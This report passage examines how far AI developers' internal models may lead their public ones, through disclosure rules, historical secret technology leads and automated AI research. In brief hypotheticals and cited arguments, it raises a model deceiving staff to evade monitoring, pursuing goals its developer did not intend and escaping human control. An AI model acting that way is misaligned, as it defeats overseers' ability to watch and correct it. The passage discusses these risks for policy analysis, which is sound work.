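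They also point out that companies already publish some of this information when it suits them. For example, Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI has described using its coding product, Codex, to debug the training of new Codex models. These examples weaken the claim that any disclosure about internal use would cause serious harm, but they don't show that exact figures on computing power would be equally harmless.

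Security is a stronger reason for secrecy. Details of how a company monitors its models could help a thief or a misaligned model avoid detection, and government files can leak. Kwon and Casper reply that regulators of banks, nuclear plants and drug companies already protect secrets of comparable value, though doing so takes secure facilities and expert staff. The objection is also much weaker for some facts. Disclosing that a company has a model far better than its public one might help a thief choose a target, but it wouldn't help the thief steal the weights.

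Reports also take time to prepare, and tests of long research tasks are hard to run reliably. Charnock and colleagues reply that much of the material already exists, because companies run such tests for releases and write risk summaries for the states. They expect setting up the process to take most of the effort, but they haven't estimated how much. Kwon and Casper add that overly broad rules could burden ordinary research, and that a company that had to report every significant change might rush its reports.

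Disclosure could also discourage companies from looking for problems, since they would have to report what they found. Confidential reviews reduce public embarrassment, but a regulator could still object to what it reads. Illinois' audits may help, because an outsider will examine a company's controls whether or not the company does so itself.

Most of these replies rely on confidentiality, so they make a better case for telling governments more than for telling the public more.

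### One model, seven audiences

Suppose an American company finishes training a model on 4 January 2027, using more than 10²⁶ calculations. Staff in California, New York, Illinois and Ireland start using it on 1 February, and the company releases it everywhere on 1 September. It sends its state summaries at the end of January, April and July. The January summaries needn't mention the model because nobody is using it yet.

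| Who learns | When | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| California | 30 April | A summary of any risk assessment that covers the model |
| New York | 30 April | The same |
| Illinois | 30 April, if this duty already applies | The same |
| EU | Before 4 January if the early notice applies; about 1 February if internal use counts as market placement; otherwise 1 September | A notice, then a detailed report |
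| US federal government | No fixed date | Whatever the company offers or New York passes on |
| UK government | No fixed date | Whatever the company offers |
| The public | 1 September | A transparency report |

The states would hear about the model 88 days after staff first used it, and the public after 212 days. The company might have a better model by the time the first summary arrived. The summary might not name the model or describe what it can do. If the company never released the model, the public would get no transparency report on it.

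The company would have to tell governments sooner if there were an incident. Suppose it discovers on 10 March that the model has deceived staff to get around their monitoring, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The company would have to tell New York by 13 March, Illinois by the same date if the state's incident rules already applied, and California by 25 March. If EU rules cover the model, the EU deadline would fall between 12 and 25 March, depending on how serious the incident was.

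## Secret technology leads in cryptography and defence

Outsiders rarely know when a developer finished an unreleased AI model or when a rival will match it. Leads are easier to measure for older secret technologies, because their owners have since disclosed them. Each case has three dates: the secret discovery, the first independent discovery in public, and the disclosure of the secret work. The lead is the time between the first two, not the time from secret discovery to disclosure, which can be decades longer.

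The famous cases are a biased sample, because agencies may never disclose some of their leads and historians have little reason to write about secrets that gave nobody an advantage. A fair test has to include secrets that leaked, came too late to be useful or protected something others already had.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

Two people who wanted to exchange coded messages once had to share a secret key beforehand, and armed forces struggled to manage the huge number of keys they needed. James Ellis, who worked for the code-making branch of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s everyone, including him, thought sharing a key was unavoidable. Without one, they thought, the recipient would know nothing that an eavesdropper didn't, so any message the recipient could read, the eavesdropper could read too.

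A Bell Telephone report from 1944 changed his mind. It proposed that the person listening to a phone call add noise to the line and then subtract it, which only they could do because only they knew what the noise was. The listener needed no secret from the speaker because the listener took part in the encryption. One night in bed, Ellis wondered whether this could work for ordinary coded messages, and within minutes he had a proof that it could in principle. His internal report of January 1970 imagined three enormous look-up tables that anyone could own, even the eavesdropper:

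1. The recipient picks a random secret number, looks it up in the first table and openly sends the result to the sender.
2. The sender looks up this result together with the message in the second table, and sends back the entry.
3. The recipient looks up the entry together with the secret number in the third table and finds the message.

An eavesdropper sees both transmissions but can't work back to the secret number if the tables are large and random enough. Nobody could build such tables, so GCHQ needed a calculation that did the same job.

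In November 1973, Clifford Cocks described a way to encrypt messages using a number that the recipient can share openly. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy, while finding the primes from their product is very hard. As an example with tiny primes, suppose the recipient picks 3 and 5 and openly sends their product, 15. To send the message 7, the sender calculates 7¹⁵, divides by 15 and sends the remainder, 13. The recipient, who knows the primes, can work out that the message leaves the same remainder as 13³ when divided by 5, which is 2, and the same remainder as 13 when divided by 3, which is 1. The only number below 15 with both remainders is 7.

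Malcolm Williamson found a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public. Suppose both start from the numbers 2 and 11, which anyone may know. One secretly picks 3 and sends 2³, or 8. The other secretly picks 4, calculates 2⁴, or 16, and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. The first person then raises 5 to the power 3, and the second raises 8 to the power 4. Both results leave a remainder of 4 when divided by 11, so 4 is their shared key, which neither of them sent. Real systems use numbers so large that an eavesdropper can't recover the secret powers.

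The American researchers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman suggested the general idea in a conference paper in June 1976, more than six years after Ellis's report. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT described the RSA cipher in April 1977. Cocks's method is a special case of RSA and came almost three and a half years earlier.

GCHQ's lead in key exchange is less certain. Diffie and Hellman published the method in November 1976, and Williamson's internal report on it is dated 10 August 1976. By these dates, GCHQ was three months ahead. Ellis writes that Williamson thought of the method much earlier than he wrote it up, but doesn't give a date.

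GCHQ disclosed its discovery of public-key cryptography in December 1997, a few days after Ellis died, according to Schneier's *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (1998). Diffie accepted that the two groups had made the discovery in parallel, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. GCHQ had lost its lead on these ideas two decades earlier. By 1997, public-key methods had become the basis of most regularly used internet security protocols, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast*.

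Ellis deliberately left out specific uses of the technique, so his account shows that GCHQ knew more than the public but doesn't show that it could do more. GCHQ also didn't lead in every part of the field, because outside researchers soon had ideas it lacked. In October 1977, Ralph Merkle and Hellman presented a public-key cipher based on a different mathematical problem, which Ellis says nobody in the secret community had anticipated. Ciphers of that type later proved weak.

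### Differential cryptanalysis and the design of DES

IBM, encouraged by the US National Security Agency (NSA), kept a longer lead. In the early 1970s, a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt messages between cash machines and a central computer. In 1977, the resulting cipher became a US national standard, the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Don Coppersmith, who helped design it, disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (1994) that by 1974 the team knew a powerful method of breaking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis. IBM called it the "T attack".

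DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a 56-bit key and 16 rounds of the same procedure. Each round combines message bits with key bits using XOR, which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. It then uses eight fixed tables, called S-boxes, to replace each group of six bits in the result with four bits.

Differential cryptanalysis follows the difference between two messages through these rounds. An attacker who follows a single message soon loses track of it, because unknown key bits enter at every step, but the same key bits enter both messages and cancel out of the difference. Suppose parts of the two messages are 1011 and 0010, which differ in the first and last bits. If the key bits are 0110, XOR turns the parts into 1101 and 0100, which still differ in only the first and last bits. The attacker therefore knows how the inputs to an S-box differ without knowing the key.

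The attack works because S-boxes make some output differences more likely than others. If all output differences were equally likely, each would occur for two of the 32 input pairs with a given difference. Coppersmith cites an input difference for which one output difference occurs for eight of the 32. An attacker can chain likely differences through all the rounds, have the target machine encrypt an enormous number of message pairs, and look for pairs that end with the predicted difference. Those pairs reveal parts of the key.

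IBM chose the S-boxes to make this as difficult as possible. Under one of its rules, no output difference could occur for more than eight of the 32 pairs, so the attacker's prediction has at most a one in four chance of holding at each S-box where the two messages differ. Other rules made differences spread to an average of at least 1.6 S-boxes per round, or about 19 over 12 rounds. If these S-boxes behave independently, the whole prediction holds for at most one pair in about 275 billion (4¹⁹). The attack on full DES that outside researchers later published needed about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ chosen messages, which Coppersmith considers infeasible.

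IBM published the cipher but not the reasons for its design. After talks with the NSA, the company concluded that explaining the design would reveal the attack, which worked on many other ciphers, and weaken the US advantage over other countries. Outsiders came close to finding the attack in 1988, when Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas against a Japanese cipher. Biham and Shamir (1990) described the attack in full in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* and used it to break a shortened, eight-round DES in a few minutes on a PC. In 1994, Coppersmith confirmed the secret lead, which had lasted about 16 years.

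The S-boxes were unusually strong, but many people had meanwhile suspected that these unexplained tables hid a trapdoor for the NSA. The agency did push for a weaker cipher by trying to shorten the key from 64 to 48 bits, according to an encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL. IBM and the NSA compromised on 56. Each bit removed halves the work of trying every key, so searching all 56-bit keys takes 1/256 of the effort needed for 64 bits.

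Coppersmith's disclosure may also have been incomplete. According to the second edition of Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, Shamir challenged him to say that he knew of no stronger attack on DES, and Coppersmith didn't answer. The sixteen-year lead may therefore not have been the largest one the designers or the NSA had.

### Stealth aircraft and spy satellites

The F-117, an American attack aircraft that is hard to detect by radar, first flew in 1981 and entered service in 1983. The US Air Force didn't acknowledge it until November 1988. No other country is known to have had a comparable aircraft by then, so in this case the American lead lasted longer than the secrecy. The United States was ahead mainly in engineering. In 1962, a Soviet physicist, Pyotr Ufimtsev, had openly published some of the theory of how edges scatter radar waves, and the American designers used his work.

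Corona, the first successful US spy satellite programme, stayed secret for much longer than its technical lead lasted. It returned its first photographs from orbit in August 1960, and the Soviet Union had a working photographic satellite in 1962. The US government declassified Corona only in 1995. For most of those 35 years, it hid the programme's existence from the American public while the Soviet Union had the same kind of system. The dates for Corona and the F-117 are the commonly reported ones and still need checking against official histories.

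### Physicists fail to keep a secret in 1939

In early 1939, physicists had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium atom. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, it could start a chain reaction and possibly make a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, tried to keep research on this question from Nazi Germany. He wanted scientists in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark to share their results privately and delay publishing them.

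When Szilard first raised the idea with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied "Nuts!" He later agreed to hold back the Columbia group's finding that splitting uranium releases neutrons. But Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris had found the same thing and published it in March. Szilard's friends then asked Joliot to delay any further results. Leading British physicists and a group in Washington had promised to support the plan.

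Joliot refused in early April, partly because he believed in open science. His team also expected someone else to publish if they didn't, and losing the credit might have cost them funding for research on nuclear power. They doubted that private copies would stay out of Germany, and they had seen a mistaken news report that an American group had already announced their discovery. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split atom, which was too high but convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. German scientists wrote to their government about it and Britain began official research, so secrecy gave the Americans no lead in this case.

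Secrecy worked better a year later, when war had changed people's minds. In June 1940, as France was falling, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals, without government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee before printing them. Authors could keep credit for the date of their discovery. Szilard had also suggested extra pay for young physicists, because not publishing would damage their careers.

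One withheld result was Fermi and Herbert Anderson's finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing neutrons in a reactor. German scientists measured carbon later in 1940, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war, but Germany's programme had other troubles. Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina (2025), in *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory*, mainly blame its poor priorities and management.

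The early censorship was also incomplete. On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a paper on making the element neptunium, the first step towards plutonium, by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, who hadn't seen the connection to a bomb. Louis Turner of Princeton, however, had worked out that a reactor could make a new element suitable for splitting, and Szilard persuaded him to delay his paper. According to APS News (2024), the papers on the discovery of plutonium came out only in April 1946, eight months after a plutonium bomb destroyed Nagasaki.

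### Flerov's inference and the Soviet bomb

Breit's censorship unintentionally alerted a Soviet physicist to the secret research. In 1942, Georgy Flerov searched foreign journals for new articles on fission and found none from the previous two years, according to the Linda Hall Library, a US science library. Fission had been among the busiest subjects in physics, so he concluded that the physicists who had stopped publishing were working on a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb programme.

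His reasoning was right, but the letter may have made little difference. A Soviet spy had already obtained the MAUD Committee's report, in which British scientists concluded that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of enriched uranium. The report reached Moscow in October 1941. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says nothing happened at first. The German army was advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected disinformation. Stalin approved a project only in September 1942, after further intelligence, and it stayed small until Hiroshima.

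Soviet physicists also learned a good deal without spies. Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton estimated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. They built on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in Britain, who had published it openly before he helped show the British government that a bomb was feasible. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish it.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on 29 August 1949. The Soviet scientists knew that a bomb would work, and they had a description of the American plutonium bomb from Klaus Fuchs, a spy at Los Alamos. Khariton's team didn't trust the description and checked everything themselves. Kovalchuk and colleagues estimate that intelligence saved about a year. They work at the institute that ran the Soviet project, so they have reason to credit its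 scientists, but Holloway also thinks those scientists could have built a bomb without the intelligence, though more slowly. By 1951, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet programme, many of them mining uranium.

The United States kept the hydrogen bomb more secret than the atomic bomb, but this didn't give it a longer lead. According to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books, Holloway found no evidence of useful leaks about the hydrogen bomb. Soviet scientists still developed their own design, and in November 1955 they tested a more powerful one that resembled the American design, about three years after the United States first tested such a device. By then the Soviet Union had the factories, materials and experience it had lacked in 1945, so comparing the two leads doesn't show how much the spying had mattered.

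A country can also keep a technology secret from others that already have it. In 1940, Denmark offered to sell the Soviet Union its secret method of protecting ships from magnetic mines. Scientists from a Leningrad institute inspected a Danish ship and found its equipment cruder than their own, and the Soviet government refused the offer, according to Kovalchuk and colleagues.

### How long the leads lasted

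| Technology | Secret work | Match by others | Disclosure | Lead | How long the secret lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea of public-key cryptography | January 1970 | June 1976 | December 1997 | 6 years | 28 years |
| Cocks's cipher | November 1973 | April 1977 | December 1997 | 3 years | 24 years |
| Williamson's key exchange | August 1976 at the latest | November 1976 | December 1997 | at least 3 months | at least 21 years |
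| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974 at the latest | 1990 | 1994 | 16 years | 20 years |
| Corona satellites | August 1960 | 1962 | 1995 | 2 years | 35 years |
| F-117 | 1981 | none known by 1988 | November 1988 | more than 7 years | 7 years |
| Neutrons from fission | March 1939 | March 1939 | April 1939 | none | weeks |
| Atomic bomb | July 1945 | August 1949, with stolen plans | August 1945 | 4 years | 3 weeks |

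The lead in public-key cryptography is counted from a report on the idea, while the lead on the bomb is counted from a working device. Counting from the first plans for the bomb would make that lead several years longer.

How long a secret lead lasted seems to depend more on how many capable people were working on the same problem than on how well anyone guarded the secret. GCHQ and IBM had their leads when few people outside government studied cryptography. Strong groups in several countries were studying fission, and two of them found the same result within weeks of each other. The bomb required enormous industrial plants as well as knowledge, which slowed rivals even after its existence was public.

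### Conditions for secrecy at AI developers

*Lock Down the Labs*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, retells Szilard's campaign to argue that AI companies treat security "as an afterthought" and should guard their research much better. A forum post, *Does the USG have access to smarter models than the labs*, asks whether the US government might secretly be ahead of the AI companies, as the NSA once was in cryptography. It concludes that this is unlikely, because the NSA had the most money, the first pick of talent and a head start, whereas a government couldn't spend a trillion dollars on AI or build giant data centres without anyone noticing.

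The post's argument applies to governments, and the historical accounts of GCHQ, DES and fission don't cover AI companies. The comparison between AI companies and secret agencies is therefore an inference from how each kind of organisation works.

| Condition | Secret cryptographers | Manhattan Project | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Few outsiders until the mid-1970s | Physicists in several countries | Several companies with similar methods |
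| Staff | Cleared | Cleared, but with spies among them | Free to join a rival |
| Users | Government and the armed forces | The armed forces | Paying customers worldwide |
| Outside funding | Government | Government | Investors who expect growth |
| Reason to publish | Almost none | None during the war | To attract customers, staff and investors |
| Visible signs | Few | Huge plants in remote places | Large data centres |

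Competition is the strongest reason to expect shorter leads in AI. Developers hire from the same field and use similar methods, so when one company makes a discovery, others can probably make it too. In this respect, AI resembles fission research in 1939 more than cryptography in 1970. But training a frontier model takes vast computing power, so a discovery may spread quickly to a few rich companies and slowly to everyone else, as happened with the atomic bomb.

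Customers and investors push AI companies to release their models, whereas GCHQ lost no sales by keeping its work secret. Ellis explains that most scientists gain from their work by publishing it, while cryptographers gain most by limiting what adversaries know. An AI company is usually closer to the ordinary scientist, but it is closer to the cryptographer if it gets more value from using a model internally than from selling it.

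The IBM case shows that companies can keep secrets. IBM had customers and shareholders, yet its engineers knew about differential cryptanalysis for 20 years without publishing anything about it. The company could still sell the benefit, because a bank could use a stronger cipher without learning why it was stronger. An AI developer can similarly use a secret training method to improve a public model. But secrecy was easier for IBM because, for most of that time, hardly anyone outside was close to finding the method, and the NSA wanted it kept quiet for national security reasons.

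Such a secret is harder to keep in AI because staff change employers and take what they have learned with them, even if they take no documents. Breit's committee succeeded partly because most physicists had come to see publication as a danger to their own side in a war. AI researchers at competing companies have no comparable shared reason to keep each other's methods secret. The promise of later credit reassured physicists in 1940, but it would matter little to an AI researcher with a job offer now.

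Flerov's method would also work less well on AI companies. He could draw a conclusion from missing papers because physicists had published freely until 1940. AI developers already keep many of their methods secret, so a new silence would be harder to notice. A sudden change in what a company publishes could still be informative, particularly if several companies stopped writing about the same subject at once. But companies might do that for ordinary commercial reasons, and an outsider would have no way to tell.

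The size of an organisation's facilities alone doesn't reveal what it has achieved. The Manhattan Project's plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge were enormous, yet the news of Hiroshima astonished German physicists interned in England. Data centres today are much easier to find, and companies announce many of them. They indicate how much computing power a developer may have, but not whether it has found a better training method. A technique known to only a few people, as differential cryptanalysis once was, is therefore easier to hide than an advance that depends on more chips.

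Theft could end an AI lead much faster than it ended the nuclear one. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* predicts that China will target internal models as its own AI industry catches up. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, but the Soviets still had to find uranium, build reactors and test every part of the design. Someone who stole a model's weights could run the finished model once they had suitable chips and software. They would still need people and computing power to build the next model, so the original developer could regain its lead if it kept improving its models faster than the thief did.

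## How automated AI research could widen the gap

An unreleased AI model might help its developer build the next one, because AI companies increasingly use their models for AI research. If each internal model speeds up work on its successor, the developer's lead over the public will grow faster and faster, even if the delay before each release stays the same. Several writers expect this to widen the gap considerably. Critics doubt that AI speeds up research enough to do so, or that companies could afford to keep the results to themselves.

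### The mechanism in four steps

1. A developer's staff use a new internal model to do research faster.
2. Faster research brings the next model sooner, or makes it better than it would have been.
3. Staff switch to the new model, and research speeds up again.
4. Customers get each model only after the release interval, so the best model they can use dates from an earlier, slower stage.

The capability gap is then the progress the developer made during the last release interval. At a steady pace this is the pace times the interval, as before. When the pace changes, it is the sum of the progress made at each moment of the interval:

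gap at time *t* = ∫ *r*(*s*) d*s*, from *s* = *t* − *d* to *s* = *t*

Suppose the pace, *r*, has just reached 15 ECI points a year and doubles every six months. After *t* years, *r* is 15 × 2^(2*t*), and with a release interval of *d* years, the gap is 10.82 × (2^(2*t*) − 2^(2*t* − 2*d*)). With a six-month interval, the gap is 10.82 × (1 − 0.5) = 5.4 points at the start and 10.82 × (4 − 2) = 21.6 points a year later.

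| Time | Pace, points a year | Gap with a six-month interval | Gap with a twelve-month interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 15 | 5.4 | 8.1 |
| Six months later | 30 | 10.8 | 16.2 |
| A year later | 60 | 21.6 | 32.5 |

The first gap is smaller than the 7.5 points that a steady pace of 15 would give, because the pace was half as high six months earlier. If five points still meant a doubling of the length of task a model can handle, internal models could handle tasks about twice as long as public models could at a gap of 5.4 points, and about 20 times as long at a gap of 21.6 points.

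The doubling every six months is only an assumption. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is a single doubling.

### Speed and withholding

If the interval stays at six months, the gap in this example quadruples even though the company doesn't withhold models for longer than before. If the interval grows to twelve months by the end of the year, perhaps because the company prefers to keep its best models to itself, the gap reaches 32.5 points.

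Withholding models widens the gap more when progress is fast. An extra six months of waiting adds 2.7 points to the gap at the start of the example and 10.8 points a year later. To keep the gap at 5.4 points after a year, a company would have to release models about five weeks after finishing them instead of six months.

### What proponents expect

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, includes both effects. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, focuses on models that are good at AI research because automating more of the research lets it move faster. When it finishes training Agent-1 for internal use, its best public model is the weaker Agent-0. OpenBrain later withholds Agent-2 from the public, officially because of its dangers, though it also wants to focus on internal research. The scenario illustrates an argument but isn't evidence for it, and its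 authors call predicting such a future "impossible".

Apollo Research's report on internal deployment describes AI researchers as a frontier developer's scarcest and most valuable workers. According to Stix and colleagues, a company that could use AI to go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions might consider the revenue from selling access small in comparison. Selling the model would also give rivals the same advantage. Stix and colleagues therefore expect companies to reduce external releases and to keep some models internal for as long as they are in use. They warn of a "winner takes all" competition in which the leader can use its lead to get further ahead.

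Delaney and Acharya similarly ask, "Why give competitors the same tools that could accelerate your own research?" They cite Gemini for Google, a coding assistant that Google trained on its own data and offered only to its staff. But that tool may be of little use outside the company, so keeping it internal is weak evidence that Google would withhold a better general model.

Proponents worry about a wider gap partly because a model can do harm without being released. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, describes three ways this could happen: a thief could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or it could pursue goals its developer didn't intend. METR objected to companies imposing these risks on people who don't know the model exists. The essay doesn't predict a wider gap, but one would make each risk more serious because the unreleased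 model would be more capable.

In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo applies the concern to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that a company will train such a system before 2030, and argues that doing so in secret would make it more likely that humans lose control of the system or that a few people gain too much power. Stix and colleagues also fear that an "intelligence explosion", a rapid and self-reinforcing rise in AI capabilities, could happen inside a company and give it power that outsiders had not noticed.

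### How much models speed up research

AI doesn't yet do research without people. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes today's agents as able to run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. It treats models that build and train their own successors as a possible later stage. But internal models can widen the gap before that stage if they help human researchers get more done.

Code output gives some indication of how much AI models help with research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as much code a day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. METR researcher Thomas Kwa used this figure to estimate research output. If researchers used to spend half their time coding, a standard economic model implies that eight times as much code raises output per researcher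 by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

The result depends little on whether coding can replace other kinds of work. If it can't, researchers would have moved their time to whatever was holding them up, so total code could have risen eightfold only if each hour of coding had become far more productive. That productivity gain would have freed a great deal of time for other work.

But eight times as much code may be less than eight times as useful, because AI tends to write longer programs and people now ask for programs they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. If AI uses 1.8 times as many lines for the same job, Kwa's estimate falls to about 2.1. His central guess is 2.5. A colleague at METR disagrees and suggests that AI code could be 1.5 times as long, with half of it nearly worthless, which would give about 1.6.

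The company as a whole speeds up less than its researchers do. Kwa estimates its speedup using a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, under which the pace of research is proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55 if computing power stays the same. Making researchers 2.8 times as fast then speeds up research by a factor of about 1.8, and making them 1.6 times as fast speeds it up by about 1.3. If the release interval stayed the same, a 5-point gap would grow to about 9 points in the first case and 6.5 in the second.

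The futurist Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026), he cites OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. The company's models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of roughly 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average. On METR's coding tests, by contrast, Mythos Preview had the same success rate on three-hour tasks. Naam also cites Anthropic data in which Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none on its own.

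These figures are good evidence that benchmarks overstate how close AI is to doing research alone. They are weaker evidence against a widening gap, because a model that needs correcting every 15 minutes can still save a researcher hours a day. It is harder for proponents to explain why the figures had not improved by July, although staff may have given better models harder tasks of the same length. Naam also wrote before METR published its evidence of faster progress at Anthropic.

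### Whether faster research yields better models

A company with many more ideas still has to test them. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments. Automated researchers could propose new experiments much faster than companies can add the chips to run them.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel nevertheless expects a dramatic speed-up. He estimates that an automated researcher would do about 50 times as much work a week as a human, because it would work ten times as fast and never stop (quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*). By Greenblatt's rule, making all research labour 50 times as fast with the same chips would multiply the pace by about 8.6.

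That rule assumes that extra thinking can partly replace experiments, for example by helping researchers choose which ones to run. If every improvement needed a fixed number of experiments of a fixed size, the pace of improvement couldn't rise faster than the supply of chips. Two of Cunningham's co-authors tried to measure how far labour can replace experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

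Training may need more chips too. One study cited by Cunningham and colleagues found that algorithmic efficiency, the ability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year in frontier-sized training runs but only 1.5 a year in small ones. Many discoveries may therefore help only in larger runs. In an extreme case, a developer could automate its research, find excellent new algorithms and then see its models stop improving until it built more data centres.

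A less pessimistic explanation is that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large runs because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might find more methods that work at a fixed size. Nobody can tell from past data which explanation is right, because computing power grew throughout.

The supply of computing may not keep growing so fast, because power, money and public opposition could all limit it. Developers in the United States cancelled at least 20 data centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

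Data could also become a bottleneck, since much of the progress that seems to come from better algorithms may come from better training data. Filtering old data more carefully is largely a one-time gain. But AI can help make new practice problems, and Patel expects automated engineers to build tens of thousands of times more training environments than companies have now.

Some improvements soon reach a limit. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, even a perfect AI engineer can only double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly improves the parts of training it is good at and progress then slows until AI can help with the rest. The gap would widen during a spurt and narrow afterwards as releases caught up, provided that the company kept releasing models.

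The gap could also widen mainly in programming and mathematics, the skills that AI research rewards. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the common expectation that general superintelligence will follow soon after automated AI research. If he is right, internal models could be far ahead of public ones in programming and mathematics, yet office workers might notice little difference between the two.

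### Whether the feedback sustains itself

Companies currently speed up research partly by adding people and chips. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without those additions. They call this a *self-sustaining acceleration*, and it requires three numbers that multiply to more than 1:

- **The return to research.** They estimate this at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. Tripling research effort would therefore eventually triple efficiency.
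- **The research effort gained from one more ECI point.** Nobody has measured this well.
- **The ECI points gained from better algorithms.** They estimate about 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency, which means about 7 points for a tripling.

The product exceeds 1 if an extra ECI point adds about 15% to research effort. Suppose better algorithms triple efficiency and add 7 points. At 15% a point, those 7 points nearly triple research effort, which is about enough to triple efficiency again. At 9% a point, they multiply effort by only about 1.8, so the next improvement is smaller.

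Their rough estimate of the actual figure is a 9% productivity gain per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported being about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think staff very likely exaggerated, so the true figure for that period is probably lower. But they expect each extra point to be worth more as models improve. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, which suggests the company was getting much more value from it.

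In Anthropic's later polls, staff credited the newest internal model with twice the gain they had reported for Mythos 5, but this doesn't raise the 9% figure. If the internal model is about as capable as Fable 5.2, it is roughly 11 points ahead of Mythos 5, so the reported gain grew by only about 6.5% per point. The polls are weak evidence, though, so the true figure could still be above the threshold.

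Naam thinks the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He is much more pessimistic than Cunningham and colleagues, because going from 9% to 15% requires less than a doubling. In Cunningham and colleagues' formula, a shortfall as large as Naam's would mean that AI had made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points, compared with the fourfold gain that staff reported. Better productivity measurements could therefore settle much of the disagreement.

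A feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still widen the gap. If each point raises productivity by 9%, the loop's strength is 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.59. When more chips and staff raise efficiency by 1%, the resulting better models raise it by another 0.59%, then 0.35%, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%. If inputs grow steadily, progress would eventually be 2.4 times as fast as without feedback, and the gap would be 2.4 times as large at the same release interval. If AI had only doubled productivity over the 16 points, the factor would be about 1.4.

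The estimate could easily be wrong. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, describes the calibration as "very loose" and says they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. In an August 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20% chance, and specialist forecasters 8%, that by 2029 effective computing power (chips multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast.

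Even a self-sustaining acceleration need not become an explosion. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord argues that the outcome depends on the generation time, which is how long it takes to go around the loop once. If successive generations took six months, three months, one and a half months and so on, an unlimited number would fit into a year. But if training and testing a model always took at least a month, a year could contain at most 12 generations, so progress could be very fast but would not become infinite.

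Shorter generations also put the public more generations behind, even if the release interval stays the same. With a six-month interval, the public is one generation behind if a developer produces a new model every six months, and six generations behind if it produces one every month.

### Revenue against secrecy

Companies need customers, which is the most obvious objection to the idea that they will withhold more. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* argues that developers have strong incentives to get their systems adopted across the economy, and that using models internally doesn't remove the obstacles to very rapid progress. Revenue also pays for the chips and data that improve the next model, so a company that stopped selling could slow its own research.

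Proponents can reply that a company can keep its best model and still earn money by selling the previous one, or by using the best model to train a cheaper product. Investors may also pay for research before it earns anything. Cunningham and colleagues note that investors, not customers, provide most of the money that AI developers spend. Safe Superintelligence is an extreme case. Its only planned product is a safe superintelligence, so it may never sell any earlier model it builds.

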